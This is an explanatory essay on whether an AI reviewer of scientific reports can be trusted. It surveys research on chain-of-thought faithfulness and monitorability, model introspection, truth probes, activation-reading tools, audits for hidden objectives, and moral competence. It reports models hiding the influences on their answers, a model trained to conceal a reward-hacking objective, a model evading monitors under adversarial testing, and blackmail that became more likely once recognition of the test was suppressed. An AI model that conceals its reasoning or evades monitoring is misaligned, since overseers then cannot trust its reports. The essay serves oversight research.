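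The referee that approves a report because of the laboratory's fame and then defends it on statistical grounds produces an unfaithful trace. But if the trace mentions the laboratory three times, a monitoring program that has learned to associate such mentions with favouritism could still flag it. Even if a trace is faithful and sets out every step the referee took, including a wrong assumption that no two patients shared a number, a monitor that knows too little about the data won't spot the bad verdict.

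Researchers can score a monitor directly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) multiplies the share of influenced answers the monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced answers it doesn't flag. With shares of 90% and 80%, a monitor scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the model's computation directly, so most tests infer it from how the model behaves when something changes.

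### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a wrong option (for instance, that a Stanford professor favours it). They then look for cases where the model switches to that option. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful reasoning trace should mention it.

Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

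Suppose the agency adds a note from its director to 200 reports, and the note changes 40 verdicts. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, the referee would acknowledge the note in its traces for 10 of those verdicts. A reviewer who relied on the traces would miss the note's effect on the other 30.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. Model size explained little of the difference. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as a leaked answer key (79.4%), and least often acknowledged a claim that they had given the hinted answer before (35.5%).

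These percentages depend heavily on how faithfulness is measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found, and Young suggests that more explicit hints and a looser standard of acknowledgement partly explain the difference. For the professor hint, one grader counted 53.9% of traces as faithful. Another, which mostly searched for key phrases, counted 97.3%, though a trace can mention the professor without saying that his opinion decided the answer.

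Young also ran a rough keyword search on the traces and the final answers that users see, and found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and never in its final answers. An agency that read only the referee's final explanation would miss most of what the trace contained.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without artificial hints planted in them. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

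### Editing the reasoning

Another test is to change a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it. They found that models could still reach the right answer after such changes, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). According to Young, how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied substantially by task.

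The agency could try this by finding a trace in which the referee noted duplicate patient numbers and replacing that line with "all patient numbers are unique". If the verdict changes to "supported", the written step had some influence on it, but not necessarily in the way its words suggest. If the verdict stays the same, the referee may have ignored its own trace, or it may have rechecked the report and found that the sentence was false, as a good referee should. It is hard to tell from this test which happened.

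### Predicting the next answer

If the referee rejects a report because the sample is too small, it ought to accept the same report with a large enough sample. A faithful explanation should therefore help an observer predict what the model will do when the question changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
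2. A second model sees the question and the answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question.
3. The second model predicts again, this time with the explanation.

They scored each explanation by the share of possible improvement it delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it recovers 6 of the 20 missing points, which is a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

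Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

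Earlier results were worse. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's behaviour.

But Mayne and colleagues' questions had only a handful of features, and the main tests changed at most two at a time. Behaviour in ordinary use can have stranger causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator search for odd responses to realistic prompts and edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts. In reasoning models, Karvonen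 and colleagues found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the reasoning trace.

Developers can train models to produce better traces. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded traces that let another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. This made a monitor 35 points more accurate at detecting the influence of planted cues. The improvement was only 2 points on more general alterations, and it didn't carry over to cues that argued against an option instead of for it. The agency could probably use this method to train its referee to disclose the influence of flattery from the director, but it shouldn't assume that the referee would then disclose every other influence.

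### Why one property doesn't prove the other

In November 2026, Li and colleagues used two case studies to argue that evidence of faithfulness can't substitute for evidence of monitorability, or vice versa.

In the first, models analysed pieces of code for security flaws. Tests on the activations of one model, DeepSeek-14B, gave some evidence that an internal signal linked to its stated reasoning affected its answers. A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer, then graded 59 of its analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury chose the right grade 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case it accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that null characters hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop reading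 at the same null character.

The second study used a hint that an expert favoured a wrong option. A monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. However, a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the trace was faithful. Most traces (73%) mentioned the expert, but all seven attempts to find a compact part of the network responsible for the effect failed.

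Neither study includes a trace that anyone has shown to be fully faithful or clearly unfaithful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't prove that the two properties are independent. But they do show how a careless inference could go wrong. The security study is more worrying for the agency, because the jury did badly even though it had a reference answer, and there won't be one for the thousand-page reports.

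Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a trace should state which links they tested and which they assumed in the chain from computation to trace to answer to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring needs.

### How training changes the trace

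Korbak and colleagues called monitorability a "fragile" opportunity because it depends on how developers train their models. If training rewards only the final answer, it doesn't directly push the model to make its trace look good, which is a large part of why traces are informative. But such training doesn't keep the trace in readable English either, and the trace may drift away from it as developers scale up the training. Rewarding traces for looking harmless could just teach models to write harmless-looking traces. Even a reward for pleasing final answers may affect the trace, because the same weights produce both.

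*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports that training models to reason more briefly does not always make their reasoning traces less faithful or harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers easy-to-run measures of whether a reader can follow the trace and whether the trace covers the reasoning behind the answer, which are two parts of monitorability.

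In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. But the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which it describes as "substantial" (quoted in The Stack).

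In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra's traces also reveal less, so if the system that raised the flags relied partly on traces, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour it missed. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

Changes in model architecture could weaken monitoring further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

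### Asking the model what influenced it

The agency could also ask the referee what had swayed it. To answer truthfully, the referee would need some access to its own processing, which is hard to test when nobody knows what went on inside. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by planting a known concept in a model's activations. He recorded the activations in response to a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injected thought before using the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output.

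In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines the inner workings of smaller models. The ranges below show how much the results depended on which layer the researchers altered.

| Model | Reported a planted concept | Reported it and named it correctly | Reported one when nothing was planted |
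|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | 20% or more | About 20%, at the best setting | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The models missed most of the concepts the researchers injected, but they rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. Zero false reports in 30 trials is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The low rate comes from later training. Straight after pretraining, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials with no injection, about as often as in trials with one. The wording of the question also affects how often models make false reports. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything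 unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with an injected concept. Just two of the 50 answers in the second group seemed to reflect the concept.

A model's denial is also weak evidence. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that almost always denied having a planted concept, although its activations contained clear signs of one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to planted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6%.

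Lederman and Mahowald found that models are much better at noticing that something is odd than at saying what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had planted. Altered models also claimed experiences they couldn't have had. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that detecting a concept and naming it rely on largely separate parts of the network.

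A planted word is very different from a bias towards famous laboratories, so these rates don't carry over to the referee. But the pattern suggests that the referee could correctly detect that something had affected its judgement, then wrongly attribute the effect to the sample size because that is the usual explanation.

### Don't human experts rationalise too?

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with an influential 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up plausible causes for their own behaviour. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

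A defender of the model referee could fairly say that we trust doctors and journal reviewers without demanding an accurate account of what went on in their heads. We rely on their track records, and other people can check their arguments. If a reviewer points out a fatal error because he dislikes the author, the error is still fatal, and the same is true of a fatal error that a model points out, whatever led the model to it.

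The comparison is weaker where nobody can check the argument and the agency is using the stated reasons as evidence about the judge. We have a fair idea of people's usual hidden motives, such as money, friendship and vanity, and conflict-of-interest rules deal with some of them. We know much less about what sways a model, which may be something as odd as a variable's name. Unlike a thousand human reviewers, one referee model would also bring the same quirk to every report.

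Models do have one big advantage. Unlike a human expert, the referee won't remember having read a report before, so the agency can show it the same report as often as it likes with a different laboratory on the cover.

### What a faithful rationale would add

The agency can also test the referee's rationales on reports whose verdicts it can't check, because the tests for hints, edited traces and altered questions, like the earlier test for sycophancy, don't need an answer key. The agency could take a thousand-page report, change the laboratory's name or remove a key analysis, and see whether the verdict changed as the rationale implied. But a report that long contains a great many things that could be altered, and the agency would still have to think of the right ones.

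Suppose the rationale gives the model's actual reasons for its verdict. Those reasons are that the merge on page 600 matched patients correctly and the effect survived three different analyses, and that the evidence therefore supports the conclusion. The agency then knows which parts of the report the verdict depends on, so a reviewer with a week to spare can spend it on page 600 instead of on pages picked at random. The agency also has some evidence that the laboratory's fame didn't affect the verdict. If the rationale had relied on an obviously bad reason, the agency could have rejected the verdict.

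But it wouldn't know whether the merge was correct, since a referee can report its mistakes as faithfully as its insights. It also wouldn't know about errors the referee had missed elsewhere in the report, and it might not know whether the referee tracks soundness or what convinces experts. A referee that tracks what convinces experts might truthfully report that it relied on the large sample, the standard method and the agreement between analyses. The reviewer would probably find nothing wrong with that list, because those things convince reviewers.

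## Can a model's internal states show what it believes?

The referee's rationale may leave out something on page 600 of the report that affected its verdict. But anything in the report that affects the verdict must do so through the referee's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and a developer who holds the weights can record all of them. Interpreting them is hard, because each piece of text produces thousands of these numbers at every layer.

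### A linear probe for truth

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, which turns the activations at one layer into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b))

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and researchers choose the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. For example, if a toy network's activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, and b is 0.5, then the weighted sum plus b is 1 and p is about 73%.

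To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", and record its activations at the last word. An algorithm then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's output is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. It usually also penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects and in other forms.

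Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained on simple statements could do badly on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. Adding "not" reverses whether a statement is true, so a probe that detected truth should have reversed its output too.

### What would a probe find in the audited reports?

The agency could train a probe on the referee's activations for the 1,000 labelled reports. But the probe could learn to detect either whether a report is sound or whether it convinces experts, because the labels fit both equally well and the network may represent both.

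A probe could rely mainly on whether a report would convince experts, even when the network also represents whether the report is sound. Suppose one activation is +1 for sound reports and −1 for unsound ones. Another is +2 if the report would convince experts and −2 if it wouldn't, because the network represents expert opinion more strongly. On the audited reports used to train the probe, the two always have the same sign. Many pairs of weights would therefore give identical scores on those reports, and a standard penalty on squared weights favours the pair that relies more on the stronger activation. With weights of 0.8 and 1.6, a sound audited report scores 0.8 + 3.2 = 4, which the probe converts to a 98% probability of being sound. An unsound report that convinces experts scores −0.8 + 3.2 = 2.4, which it converts to 92%.

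Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but it can't distinguish truth from expert opinion either. The agency again needs cases where the two differ. The probe's output should fall when the agency plants an error in a sound report, and stay low when the agency polishes the prose of an unsound one.

The agency would also want a causal test, since a probe can find information that the network stores but never uses. In a *causal intervention*, researchers change the representation inside the network and see whether the answer changes. This wouldn't be enough by itself, because if the referee tracks expert opinion, changing its representation of expert opinion will also change its verdicts. The agency needs to show both that the representation follows soundness in disagreement cases and that the verdict depends on it.

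### Models that withhold what they know

A model that knows something but won't say it is a useful test, because its answers differ from what it apparently believes. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The researchers examined them with the *logit lens*, which takes the model's final step of turning activations into scores for each possible next word and applies it to an earlier layer. While one model was writing hints, the probability of its secret word, "smile", peaked around layers 30 to 37.

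*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares tools of this kind with methods that don't need access to activations. In one such method, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep a secret may not apply.

Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had some of the knowledge. The researchers wrote a 90-question test with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. They took the facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and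 had another model verify them.

Having the model write the user's side, which had worked on planted secrets, made the Qwen models less honest. Three other methods worked much better:

- The researchers had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to speak.
- They put 16 of the model's own correct answers to unrelated factual questions in its prompt.
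- They trained it to be honest about unrelated subjects.

Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% afterwards. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the model. None of the methods removed every falsehood, and some may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with random chat also helped.

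The researchers also tried to detect false answers after the model had given them. The best simple method was to show the model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This did nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Asking the model to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A linear probe nearly matched the best simple method on the smaller model and did worse on the larger one, but it took much less compute to run.

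Casademunt and colleagues trained that probe on 306 pairs of examples. In the pair they show, the model makes the same true statement about blue whales both times, but the user asks for accurate information in one example and inaccurate information in the other. The probe can't have learned from this pair to tell true statements from false ones. It may have learned to recognise a model that is supposed to mislead, which would also be useful to the agency. However, the researchers chose the instructions' wording and the layer partly by checking which worked best on censored questions with known answers, and the agency has no known answers for its thousand-page reports.

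Censored models let researchers distinguish the truth from what the censors would accept, but not from what a well-informed reader elsewhere would accept, because the researchers used roughly that standard to decide which facts were true. The agency is worried about reports on which well-informed readers are wrong.

### Turning activations into words

A probe only answers the question its trainer thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that produces a written description instead. A *natural language autoencoder* works as follows:

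1. Researchers record the activations at one point in the text.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives them and writes a description.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activations.
4. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original.

The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance from the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. The descriptions make sense largely because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading the text would be thinking about. They acknowledge that this may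 have introduced biases.

The tool helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Its descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began, which suggested a fault in the training data. The researchers then found prompts in the data that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions of its internal states, it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the network supported this. The answer was right, but a user would have wrongly assumed that it came from the calculator.

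The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a quotation about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than details, and put more trust in claims that recur at several nearby points. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, because claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that says a baking recipe is about dogs. The description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the network was computing something to do with dogs.

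The researchers also can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they changed conditions that ought to affect that belief, for instance by rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests. Mentions of testing in the descriptions then fell or stayed level, as expected, though some differences were small enough to be chance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this belief in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations. These percentages can help compare tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes anything. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's own written reasoning did.

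### Changing a representation

The best evidence that a representation matters comes from changing it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that a set of activations disposes the model to say, now or later. Apart from a rescaling step, it computes

word scores = W × J × h

where h is the activations at some layer, and W is the model's own final step from activations to word scores. J is the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final layer, over a thousand sample texts. Averaging picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, even if it isn't about to say them in this one.

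When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the "ant" component, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

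They also showed how a probe could mislead. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens could express in a few words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A probe that relied on the remainder might identify concepts accurately and still reveal little about what determines the model's answers.

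In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a simulated scenario, but in 71% of them it identified the scenario as a test in its reasoning. When researchers suppressed the components for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, but its earlier restraint had depended partly on recognising the test. If the agency's referee can recognise audits, the agency could use the same method to find out whether that affects the referee's verdicts.

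The lens helps less with the agency's main problem, because it lists single words without showing how they fit together. If the list for a report included "valid" and "reviewers", the referee might have judged the report valid, or it might have predicted that reviewers would. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised behaviour may not pass through the representations that the lens can read, and judging reports is well-practised behaviour for a referee that has judged thousands of them.

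### Looking for a planted objective

Auditing exercises test whether these tools help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases in the reward models developers use for training, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. Three of four teams of human investigators, all with access to the model's weights and training data, found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

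That result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data for the invented documents. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, with an AI agent as the investigator. Anthropic reports that, without the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause 12–15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description from the autoencoder that called this a known bias of reward models.

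The agents did improve, but they still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Suppose the agency thought there was an even chance that its referee had a hidden objective, and that an audit would detect such an objective 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the chance only from 50% to about 46%. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed some of the individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well with search alone, so adding an autoencoder did not help.

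Gurnee and colleagues examined a model with the same planted objective and found the words "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top results even for unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither word in the model with the objective. But the researchers already knew which words would be significant, and an investigator who didn't might easily have overlooked them.

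### Does the model have beliefs at all?

All of this assumes that something in the network counts as what the model believes, which may not be true. A network trained to predict text could use one representation for answering questions, another for continuing stories and a third for guessing what its user thinks, and nothing might settle which of them is its own view. Different probes could then give different answers about what the model believes, with no correct answer among them.

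Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict words can't have any. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict words, so they consider it an empirical question whether a model does this. They thought the probes of 2023 hadn't answered it.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four conditions that a representation should meet, at least to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

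- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should be well informed.
- **Coherence:** it fits together logically, so that a high probability for a claim goes with a low one for its denial.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works on medicine.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when deciding what to say or do.

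An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a representation can meet the last condition for some purposes and fail it for others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The same pattern held across eight passages.

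It is hard to say which language the altered model believed the passage was in. Similarly, a person at the edge of a glass floor may sincerely say it is safe and still be unable to step onto it. We usually know enough about the person to make sense of this without deciding on a single belief.

A direct translator, meaning a reporter that outputs what the model believes, requires the model to have a belief. If the referee represents a report as sound when it writes the verdict but as doubtful when it lists follow-up experiments, the agency has to decide which representation to rely on. It could set aside the question of belief and look for the representation that best predicts which verdicts are right, but accuracy on the checkable reports wouldn't show which one to rely on for the rest.

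### What a belief would tell the agency

Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect feedback does not rule out using internal evidence, which can distinguish between two referees that have given identical verdicts.

Suppose the agency has a probe for data errors that has passed the tests with planted errors and causal interventions. The referee reads a thousand-page report and answers "supported", but the probe's output jumps at page 600. A reviewer can then check the merge on that page, even though the agency couldn't have judged the report on its own. If the error is there, the agency has also learned that the referee approved the report despite having detected a problem, which it couldn't have learned by studying the referee's past verdicts.

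If the probe's output stays low, the agency learns less. There may be no error, the referee may represent this kind of error in a way the probe doesn't detect, or the referee may have missed the error. In the last case, even an excellent probe would show only that the referee believes its mistaken verdict.

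## What would justify trust in ethics and philosophy, where no answer key exists?

The question of whether the merge on page 600 matched the right patients has an answer, even if nobody ever finds it. The agency will also face questions that may not have one. Suppose a laboratory applies for money to test a new heart valve in experiments that would kill 200 pigs, and the agency asks the referee whether it would be wrong to fund them. Competent philosophers disagree about such cases, so a panel of experts can't settle which answer to label correct. Nothing that happens later will show whether killing the pigs was justified, though the experiments may show whether the valve works.

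Carlsmith, whose example is the use of pigs in medical experiments, thinks this lack of feedback may make ethics harder than other subjects where work is difficult to check. Nobody can grade a model's forecast for 2040 yet, but a developer can grade the same model's forecasts for last month. Ethics has no equivalent check. People can see where moral opinion settles, but the settled view may be wrong, as it was in the many societies that accepted slavery for centuries.

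The right answer may also depend on people, unlike the answer about the merge. Someone who asks whether killing anaesthetised pigs is cruel is extending a concept they learned from simpler cases, such as a child kicking a dog. Carlsmith considers it plausible that no objective fact settles how to extend such a concept. People may still want it extended their way, even if they can't describe that way and don't all share it. He therefore writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy, and suggests that teaching it to a model may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them physics.

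### Moral performance and moral competence

Many people already find models' moral advice impressive. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), readers rated a language model's moral evaluations more highly than those written by people. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that in the New York Times ethics column.

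May doesn't think this shows moral expertise. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), he, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The referee performs well if it rejects a cruel experiment, but it isn't competent if it would reject any application containing the word "kill". They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it.

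Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence. One, the *facsimile problem*, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Its training text probably contains the standard moral test questions and commentary on them, so testers need new questions on which the familiar answer is wrong. One of the paper's cases is sperm donation within a family, which sounds incestuous but involves artificial insemination, not sex between relatives. A model fails if it objects for reasons that apply to typical incest. Testers can also argue against a model's answer to see whether it abandons an appropriate answer, or reaches one only after they supply the evidence.

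*Moral multidimensionality* means that many considerations can affect a moral decision, and that their relevance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers can change relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones change the model's answer.

The third obstacle is *moral pluralism*. Values differ between cultures and between areas of life, but a few companies sell the same models around the world. Haas and colleagues want widely used models to be able to draw on more than one set of values, and they suggest that a global initiative may have to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) instead summarises the obstacle as a defect in models, which can answer from several incompatible moral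 perspectives rather than one stable standpoint.

The paper proposes tests but doesn't report results. Its trick questions, like the agency's planted errors, expose only the shortcuts that testers think of. Someone also has to decide which reasons are appropriate. That is easy enough for a surprise party, but harder for a pig's death, because philosophers disagree about how much it matters.

### Finding what matters without help

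A model that reasons well about moral problems when somebody points them out might still fail to notice them itself. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models. Almost all used short cases whose writers had already picked out the relevant details, which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar compare to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information. In a thousand-page application, the referee would have to notice for itself that the anaesthetic will wear off an hour before the pigs die.

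Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in two experiments, reported in *Discerning What Matters*. They gave six models and a group of lay people 12 moral scenarios from published research, and asked them to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what other information they would need. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

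For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from unpublished everyday stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and left in irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. The table gives the estimated chance that a rater would judge each answer better than a lay person's at identifying the morally relevant features. The percentages are calculated from the study's scores with the same formula as for a reward model.

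| | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than lay people at any of the five tasks. On the new scenarios, three models did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. The models were about as good as people at explaining why a feature mattered and at reaching a clear conclusion.

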